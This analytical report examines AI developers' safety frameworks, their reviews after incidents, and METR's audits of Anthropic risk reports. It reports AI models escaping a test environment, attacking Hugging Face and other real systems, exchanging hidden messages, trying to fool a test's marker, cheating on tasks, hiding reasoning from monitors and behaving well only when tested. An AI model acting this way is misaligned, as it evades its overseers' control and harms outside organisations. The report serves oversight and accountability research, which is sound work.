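GovAI's researchers worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas Anthropic will attract less attention if it acknowledges high risk in a report and justifies release anyway. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without adding similar reports. The researchers also think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its roadmap goals.

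Critics also felt misled. The old promise was never absolute, because a footnote made an exception for careless competitors, but many people believed the promise was binding. GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting that impression. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The timing of the revision adds to the suspicion. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed that threshold. A company that can move a threshold as its models approach it has not really bound itself, although the public lost little in this case because Anthropic had already published a report on the model's sabotage risk,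 which covers similar ground to the safety argument that crossing the threshold would have required.

GovAI's researchers nevertheless came to see the rewrite more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which they considered unlikely. It could keep the promise and invoke the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to play down the risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more information in return, which they preferred. This reasonably defends Anthropic's honesty, but it also implies that the strongest commitment in any developer's framework would probably not have changed the company's conduct.

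The old policy did change Anthropic's conduct where compliance was manageable. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. This is the company's own account, and the filters had gaps, including eleven months when contractors' conversations bypassed them. Still, it is a specific example of a company changing its practice to meet a promise, as Christensen and colleagues would have expected. But Anthropic rewrote the promise when keeping it might have meant stopping while competitors continued.

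### Revisions at other developers

Google DeepMind's revisions were also mixed. In a December 2025 comparison of frameworks, METR found that the company's third version covered five kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation of people and misalignment, while OpenAI's covered three and Meta's two. The Future of Life Institute also credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to models used inside the company. But one reviewer judged that the company had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. METR, however, had listed Google DeepMind among the developers with conditions for halting, so the disagreement may be about how firm those conditions are.

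Meta's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, contained a promise to stop developing any model whose critical risks it could not reduce. By the following summer, according to the Future of Life Institute, Meta had weakened its pause commitments while adding more detail on how its models might cause harm and new provisions on loss of control. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors and lets its leaders override its internal safety advisers. (OpenAI rewrote the framework again in August 2026.)

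Anthropic clearly strengthened one of its safety promises in April 2026 by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewer. Management had previously made that choice after consulting the trust and the board. The change is procedural, but it takes some control over the reviewer away from the people whose work is under review. The Gujarat experiment suggests that such a change can matter, though it tested a much larger package of reforms.

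Developers have generally expanded the less demanding parts of their frameworks, such as the risks they consider and the reports they write, and loosened their promises to stop. They have also increasingly made those promises conditional on what other developers do. Suppose three developers each promise to pause if the other two do. They all keep their word whether they pause together or all carry on. Unless somebody checks what each is doing and tells the others when to stop, such promises don't change what developers do.

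### Disputes over whether developers kept their word

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classed as having "High" cybersecurity ability under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks developers' safety policies, claims that this classification required OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, and that the company released the model without meeting that requirement. Gallagher, who presents the group's case, notes that OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the requirement.

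According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could. But it also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

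OpenAI's interpretation is worrying even if it matches what the drafters meant, because it makes a safeguard depend on something the company can't reliably test for, so the safeguard might never apply. OpenAI also wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided whether it had complied, and no independent body could settle the matter before the release. California's Attorney General could in principle take such a dispute to court, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as violating a framework is still legally unclear.

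A similar argument arose over Google's Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. An update released on 12 February 2026 scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any "material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the Gemini 3 Pro evaluations covered the update, then added that Google had run more evaluations and that these supported the launch. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that users had been using the new model since the update, which is plausible but unproven.

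Researchers who score safety frameworks often ask for numerical thresholds, which make it easier for outsiders to see when a company departs from its promise. xAI's first framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. The August version said xAI would not release a model that lied more than half of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later general model scored 49%, which could reflect a real improvement in honesty or training aimed at the test.

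Companies can also choose which promises become legally binding. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, since the company wrote it to be easy to follow.

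## Reviews by AI developers after a scandal or an accident

Developers have time to choose the wording of their safety frameworks, but after a scandal or an accident they have to decide quickly what to admit, what to change and how much to spend on it. The first cases, at Google and OpenAI, were disputes about people. The later ones, at Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI again and Anthropic, concern what AI systems did or what customers did with them.

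### Google in 2021 and OpenAI in 2024

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics research team, left the company after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. Google said she had resigned, while Gebru said Google had fired her. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter of protest, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised a review.

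Google ran the review itself and never published the findings, so outsiders don't know whether it found that managers had treated Gebru fairly. In February 2021 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research and had been a party to the dispute, announced only procedural changes to staff. Google would handle sensitive departures differently, simplify its approval process for research papers and consider progress on diversity when assessing senior managers. On the same day, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru.

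A year later Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, a researcher who had written a rebuttal to one of its published papers on chip design. Google had declined to publish the rebuttal, and said it had good cause to fire him. The two disputes differed in many ways, but the new process hadn't ended fights over what Google's researchers could publish.

OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Two directors who had joined the board in the deal that brought him back then oversaw a review of the dismissal by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but kept the full report private. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The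 firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and said that concerns about product safety had played no part. Altman rejoined the board, which tightened its rules on conflicts of interest and set up a hotline for whistleblowers.

Two months later Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The board gave a new Safety and Security Committee 90 days to review the company's safety processes. Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee and so helped review his own company's record. In September the committee recommended independent oversight. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

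The committee also gained the power to delay a release on safety grounds. That power could lead to changes in conduct, but outsiders can't tell how often the committee has used it. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality.

### Microsoft looks twice

Microsoft examined the Israeli military's use of its services twice within five months and reached different conclusions. In early 2025 The Guardian and the Associated Press reported that the military had greatly increased its use of Microsoft's cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza. Some employees protested, and Microsoft dismissed several of them. The company reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm, which it didn't name, to investigate further.

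In May Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. The announcement restated Microsoft's position, and the admission weakened it, because reviewers who can't see how a customer uses a product will rarely find evidence of misuse.

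On 6 August The Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. In late September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft cut off some of the ministry's storage and AI services, saying it did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

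Microsoft gave up revenue and risked offending a government customer, so this was a change of conduct. The company had started to enforce its existing rule against mass surveillance.

The second review probably reached a different result because the reviewers had learned from The Guardian's article which records to look for. Better access to the customer's data doesn't explain the difference, because Microsoft said that the second review did not look at that data either. The reviewers used the company's own accounts, internal documents and emails, which had presumably been available in May. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information that the company could not obtain. The Guardian also reported that executives suspected that some staff in Israel had not been fully open with the company.

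The article also changed the company's incentives. In the worked example, a company searches harder for a fault as outsiders become more likely to find it. By August journalists had already described this fault in print, so a second finding of "no evidence" would have been very hard to defend. But the allegation became more specific, the reviewer changed and the pressure rose at the same time, so we can't tell from the two reviews which mattered most.

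The effect on the surveillance itself is doubtful. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the August article and had planned to transfer them to Amazon's. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry. In November it added a channel for employees to raise concerns about how customers use its technology, and promised stricter checks before signing sensitive contracts. These steps might help Microsoft discover the next problem without press reporting, but they are procedural.

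### xAI's promises

xAI never published a full review of its chatbot, Grok. It posted short explanations on X, the social network where Grok answers users, and each explanation came with a list of fixes.

In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. It had given a similar explanation in February, when an employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. This time xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent staff from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock.

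xAI did publish the instructions. But in July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic abuse. xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior" and blamed an update that had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. It said the underlying language model was not at fault. The faulty update had been live for 16 hours, which is hard to reconcile with monitoring around the clock. Publishing the instructions did help outsiders, who could see xAI delete a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI briefly turned off Grok's text replies on X, but released its next major model, Grok 4, the day after the worst posts.

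xAI's promised fixes covered Grok's instructions and the code around them, but the next scandal was about images. In August 2025 xAI launched an image and video tool with a "spicy" setting, and a journalist at The Verge quickly got it to produce topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. In late December users of X began asking Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

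Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users, then announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. In February 2026 Reuters reporters found that Grok still often made sexualised images of real people, even when the reporters said the person pictured had not consented.

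xAI repeatedly released features without finding out how they would behave in public, and none of its promises dealt with that. Argyris's thermostat is a fair comparison, since the company corrected each fault but didn't change its pace of release. If xAI had reviewed why it kept being surprised, it might have delayed a launch. One could argue instead that these were three separate problems and that xAI fixed the first two, since Grok did stop bringing up South Africa.

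### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's first review of 2026 seemed to have worked. An unreleased model that staff were using for long tasks had taken unauthorised actions that the company's tests had not predicted. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted access to the model, built new tests from the failures and rebuilt part of its monitoring before giving staff limited access again. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new controls caught far more of the misbehaviour. The company gave up a useful tool for a time, apparently without outside pressure.

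OpenAI published that account in the same week that it disclosed a much worse failure. Earlier in July, models that it was testing for hacking ability had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that it had left the new safeguards off during this test to measure the models' full ability. The company had not applied what it had learned about supervising models at work to the models it was testing.

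Fortune (2026) reported that week that executives elsewhere in the industry had demanded details. OpenAI's staff investigated, with help from the security firm CrowdStrike and oversight from the Safety and Security Committee set up in 2024. The resulting 37-page report came out on 26 August.

OpenAI made some damaging admissions in its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It acknowledged that an internal team had seen a model reach the internet without permission in late May, along with signs that models were leaving one another messages. The managers who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not know how significant these observations were. They repaired the system and restarted the tests, and within days the models were communicating and reaching the internet again. Monash Health had the same problem with its reviews of spinal patients, each of which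 dealt with the latest case and missed the pattern.

OpenAI also reaffirmed some of its existing practice. It reported that the safeguards on its released products would have flagged many of the models' dangerous actions, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI already had much of what it needed and had failed to turn it on. That is plausible, but the tests may overstate how well the safeguards would have worked, because OpenAI ran them itself after using what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors.

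The report also left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the models, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Those instructions would help outsiders judge how far the company had encouraged the behaviour.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to look at how the models had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment from the company, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had first said that the models broke in to steal the answers to their test. The investigators concluded that the models mainly wanted to learn how the test was marked so that they could fool the marker, and OpenAI's final account also describes this motive.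 A company that believed the first version might have concentrated on hiding the answers better.

But their work mostly covered a single week in July. Their remit did not include the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for repair, so their report can't show whether the company understood why it had missed the warnings in May.

### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI made monitoring compulsory whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to software tools. It began moving risky work into more isolated systems, and wrote clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. If staff receive a top-level alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the work. On the scale hospitals use to rate remedies, isolation is strong. The rule about alerts is weaker, because tired or hurried staff can convince themselves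 that an alarm is false.

OpenAI also took steps that slowed its own work. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped one important kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Monitoring was adding about 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored. (Some press accounts implied that it took a fifth of all OpenAI's computing, which is much more.) Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

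OpenAI's pause in work on Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack, is the clearest change of conduct in the six cases, but the attack was only one possible reason for it. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and it paused any work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required such a slowdown. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, however, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the training pause as a response to the attack.

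The attack and Astra probably both mattered. OpenAI might have tightened the rules for Astra and left the rest of its training alone if the attack hadn't happened, and it might have ended the pauses sooner if not for Astra. The pauses came before the company published its review, so publication can't have caused them, although the investigation behind the review may have.

Astra is also evidence for safety frameworks. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in 2023, when no model was close to the Critical level, and it followed the rule when a model got there, even though this meant a delay. The delay was short. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra had reached the level, judged its new safeguards good enough and said that it would release the model soon.

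OpenAI announced that it would change its framework, or "evolve" it in the company's word, just as the framework began to constrain the company. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the document no longer suited the systems it was building. There is a good case for a rewrite, because the old framework concentrated on releases and the attack happened during an internal test. But a rewrite can weaken the requirements, as revisions at other developers show.

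OpenAI made only the announcement in August and does not seem to have published a replacement by early December. In November it issued a general account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal use and public release. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

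The only figures on whether the problem will recur come from OpenAI. It built a test modelled on the attack and found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, went after forbidden targets in 56% of trials when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a known failure, but OpenAI designed the simulation and wanted to release Astra. A few months without an incident would not show that the problem was fixed either, because the models had been getting onto the internet for weeks before anyone understood what that meant.

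### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Within a day it had found three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during tests of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported them on 30 July. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test, so Claude could reach the internet.

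Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third, so it could perhaps have kept quiet without being found out. The worked example predicts that a company in that position will often stay silent, so the disclosure counts in favour of self-review. But disclosing did Anthropic less harm than it would have two weeks earlier, because OpenAI had since admitted to something worse.

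Anthropic worked on the review with Irregular, the company that had built the faulty test environments, so both were examining their own mistakes. Their first conclusion was fairly favourable to them. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", blaming the set-up of the tests more than Claude. It also noted that the most recent of the three models had stopped once it realised that its target was real. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) relayed the contrast with OpenAI, whose models had forced their way out.

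Six weeks later, in a longer analysis published on 9 September, Anthropic retracted much of this and admitted that it had relied too heavily on Claude's own account of its beliefs. It now thought that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran one incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, usually carried on until the evidence was unmistakable. The model that stopped may have done so by chance, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

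The new analysis also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed a batch of records, which Anthropic found in August while preparing files for METR, the outside group it had asked to investigate. An outside inquiry gives a developer a reason to check that its records are complete, and this one improved the self-review before METR had reported anything.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious. This is reassuring, but the result depends on simple filters, which picked out 9.2 million records, and on Claude, which reviewed them. The search did find all four known incidents again. However, Anthropic also tested a separate set of monitors that read a model's reasoning, and these missed the Mythos 5 incident because they took the model's reasoning as evidence that nothing was real. When a developer uses its own AI to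 review its AI, both may make the same mistake, which is a new form of the bias that Moore and colleagues found in auditors.

### Which of Anthropic's sacrifices count

Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models, both its own tests and those run by partners. It also paused the riskier parts of one kind of training for several weeks. By 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had restarted the tests and most of the training it had paused. It had added a system that blocks a model's attempts to break out before they take effect, which counts as a strong remedy by hospital standards. It had also asked its testing partners to follow new rules, such as confirming before each test that internet access is closed off and making sure that the task can be solved.

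These pauses were changes of conduct, though smaller ones than OpenAI's. Anthropic mentioned no delay to a model's release.

The same account describes other, more impressive sacrifices, but they began before the July review, so the review can't have caused them. In April Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. It also froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of them as faulty. This is evidence that a developer will sometimes give up product work for safety without a scandal. But the company admitted that this work had largely overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the incidents happened.

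There are some signs of improvement. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic warns against reading much into this difference, because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. The company could not find a single cause for the behaviour. A federal task force later took action over an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test, so keeping tests separate from the real world was evidently still difficult.

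METR's inquiry is the part of the response most likely to challenge Anthropic's account. The first agreement gave METR broad access for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic before, for example over one of the warning thresholds in the August risk report. It seems not to have published any findings on the four incidents by early December.

### What six cases can support

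The table sorts the responses by level. Microsoft has two rows because its two reviews ended so differently.

| Review | Restatement | Procedural change | Change of conduct | Change of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2021 | Unknown, as the findings are private | New rules on departures and research papers | None known | Doubtful, with another dispute in 2022 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Altman's conduct did not require removal | A board committee that can delay releases | None known | Nobody measured it |
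| Microsoft, May 2025 | No evidence of harm or broken terms | None announced | None | None known |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | Most of the contract could continue | A channel for staff concerns and stricter contract checks | Cut off some services to a military customer | Doubtful, as the data reportedly moved elsewhere |
| xAI, 2025 | The underlying model was not at fault | Published instructions and promised more checks | Briefly turned off text replies | New failures in July and December |
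| OpenAI, 2026 | Existing safeguards would have worked if switched on | Compulsory monitoring and rules for stopping work | Paused training, partly because of Astra | Better results in its own tests |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Mostly an operational failure, later retracted | New rules for partners and automatic blocking | Paused tests and some training | Better results in its own tests, with harmful actions still common |

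These cases are enough to show that self-reviews by AI developers sometimes come with a sacrifice, since Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each made one. They also show that a sincere-sounding list of fixes does not guarantee a smaller failure next time, since Grok's next failure after such a list was no smaller.

The six companies' episodes can't show how often a review leads to real change. Three of the six included a substantial sacrifice. Even for a random sample of six from a large number of reviews, that result would be compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 88%. These six weren't chosen at random. They are all famous cases, and companies that found a fault and hid it are missing.

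The cases also overlap, since OpenAI appears twice and its disclosure in July 2026 prompted Anthropic's search. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside system during a test (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026), and a fuller sample would include its response. Before Meta's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Three in three weeks make a pattern more likely, but they all concern the same kind of accident in one summer.

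Within those limits, the comparison suggests that developers give up more when outsiders already have specific evidence of the fault, as at Microsoft and OpenAI, or have shown what kind of fault to look for, as a competitor had just done in Anthropic's case. Google's and OpenAI's earlier reviews dealt with disputes about people, and the companies could keep the evidence private. Those reviews produced new rules and committees. xAI doesn't fit this pattern, because everybody could see what Grok had posted and the company still gave up very little. Publicity may not be enough when the owner doesn't mind the criticism and no regulator has yet imposed a penalty.

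The companies also gave up little compared with what they kept. Microsoft remained a supplier to the Israeli defence ministry, and OpenAI and Anthropic resumed most of the paused work within weeks. Resuming it may have been right if the new safeguards are as good as the companies believe, but so far most of the evidence for this comes from the companies.

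## What outsiders found when they checked developers' own reports

Since October 2025, METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's written arguments about the risks of its models. One, by Jurkovic and colleagues, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. For the other four, METR also saw evidence behind the arguments, so Anthropic and an outside reviewer have both judged the same claims.

### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4

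In the summer of 2025, Anthropic assessed the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage. By this it meant acting on their own, with aims the company did not intend, in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a back door in code or poison its successor's training data. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complicated tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted across conversations.

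METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the full report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team and samples of raw test data. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability, and asked whether it could confirm each one. To check the responses, METR planned to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but it had completed only one interview when it published the review. That employee's account broadly matched the company's.

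Anthropic was too confident in one of its answers to METR. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts but still behave just as badly. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published an account of how it had dealt with the problem.

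METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main remaining doubt was that a model might be able to hide a simple bad motive without writing out its reasoning, so evidence about complicated tasks might not rule this out. METR calls an issue "significant" if it makes a claim meaningfully uncertain without affecting the main conclusion. An earlier version of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor.

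### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was also very low but not negligible. For METR's review, Anthropic shared five passages it had cut from the public version of its report and answered more than two dozen questions. In the resulting *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR again agreed with the conclusion but thought several of the supporting claims were weak.

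METR was uncertain, for instance, about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, and Anthropic had not looked closely at how often that happened. In METR's own measurements, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks. That was probably over twice the previous model's rate, though METR warned that the comparison was not rigorous.

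Anthropic also told METR privately about faults in an experiment that tested whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The published score was probably too high, so the model was less capable of this than it had seemed. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

After reading METR's draft review, Anthropic revised its report, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the two significant issues was that Anthropic had not said clearly enough what capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see which objections the revision removed.

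These counts need care because an objection can disappear either when Anthropic corrects the text or when it gives METR a private explanation that the public can't assess. METR marks the objections it resolved in private, so readers can at least tell the two apart.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's May 2026 review dealt with a different danger, that AI might take over research and development and greatly speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe this way was very low. Most of its tests of how well the model could work on its own had become too easy to show the model's limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around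 it.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey:

- *The answers were too coarse.* The lowest probability on offer was "<50% chance". Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have given the same unanimous result as sixteen who thought it was zero.
- *The wording leaned one way.* The key question came in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
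- *Anthropic checked only the worrying answers.* Three people had first said that a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. The company questioned these five about what they had meant, but not the other 11. If any of the 11 had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out.
- *One answer was missing.* Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question, and the company had counted the missing answer as a no.

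METR had initially missed the last of these. It wrote in its March review that all five employees had changed their answers to negative after the follow-up, and learned otherwise from Anthropic while preparing the May review. Even an outsider with private access can repeat a developer's mistake if no one asks for the details behind a summary.

METR also objected to the argument as a whole. Progress could speed up enormously without full automation, for example if AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of the research.

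METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion, while calling the evidence for it "inadequate". It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. The March review had also relied on public experience.

That kind of reassurance comes too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had only its internal tests and the survey. As far as anyone can tell, it was right about the model, but its published argument had not established that.

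METR published a review, then an updated version on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the survey result and describe the software improvements as "modest", as the survey had. In the update, METR dropped its objections on those two points but kept its objections to the survey's design, because rewording could not fix the design.

### The factor of two

By August 2026 Anthropic was less sure of its position. It said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's safety framework uses a doubling of speed as a warning threshold. To meet it, progress must be, or be about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right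 now* (2026). Anthropic had updated this threshold since its previous risk report.

The confidential version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the confidential report that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

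In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. The public version said only that the figure was below two. This was true, but the figure was 1.97, and a reader might reasonably have imagined 1.5. Only someone who has read both versions can find a problem like this.

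Anthropic's public position then moved closer to METR's. Cotra reports that in early November, days before METR published, the company said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's questions may have influenced that wording, but so may the models' improvement since July or the risk of being sued for misleading investors.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

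The November review grew out of a larger project. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team spent eleven weeks at the company measuring how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equal to about two and a half full-time people, held some 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

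METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests, and the result depends on how one analyses the index.

| Method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
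| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | From 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 1.4 figure fits poorly with the main result, and METR offers two possible explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later improvement look steeper than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

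Private data helped interpret even this public part of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could suggest that one model made a sudden jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain. Mowshowitz also writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it doesn't seem to have been looking for this result.

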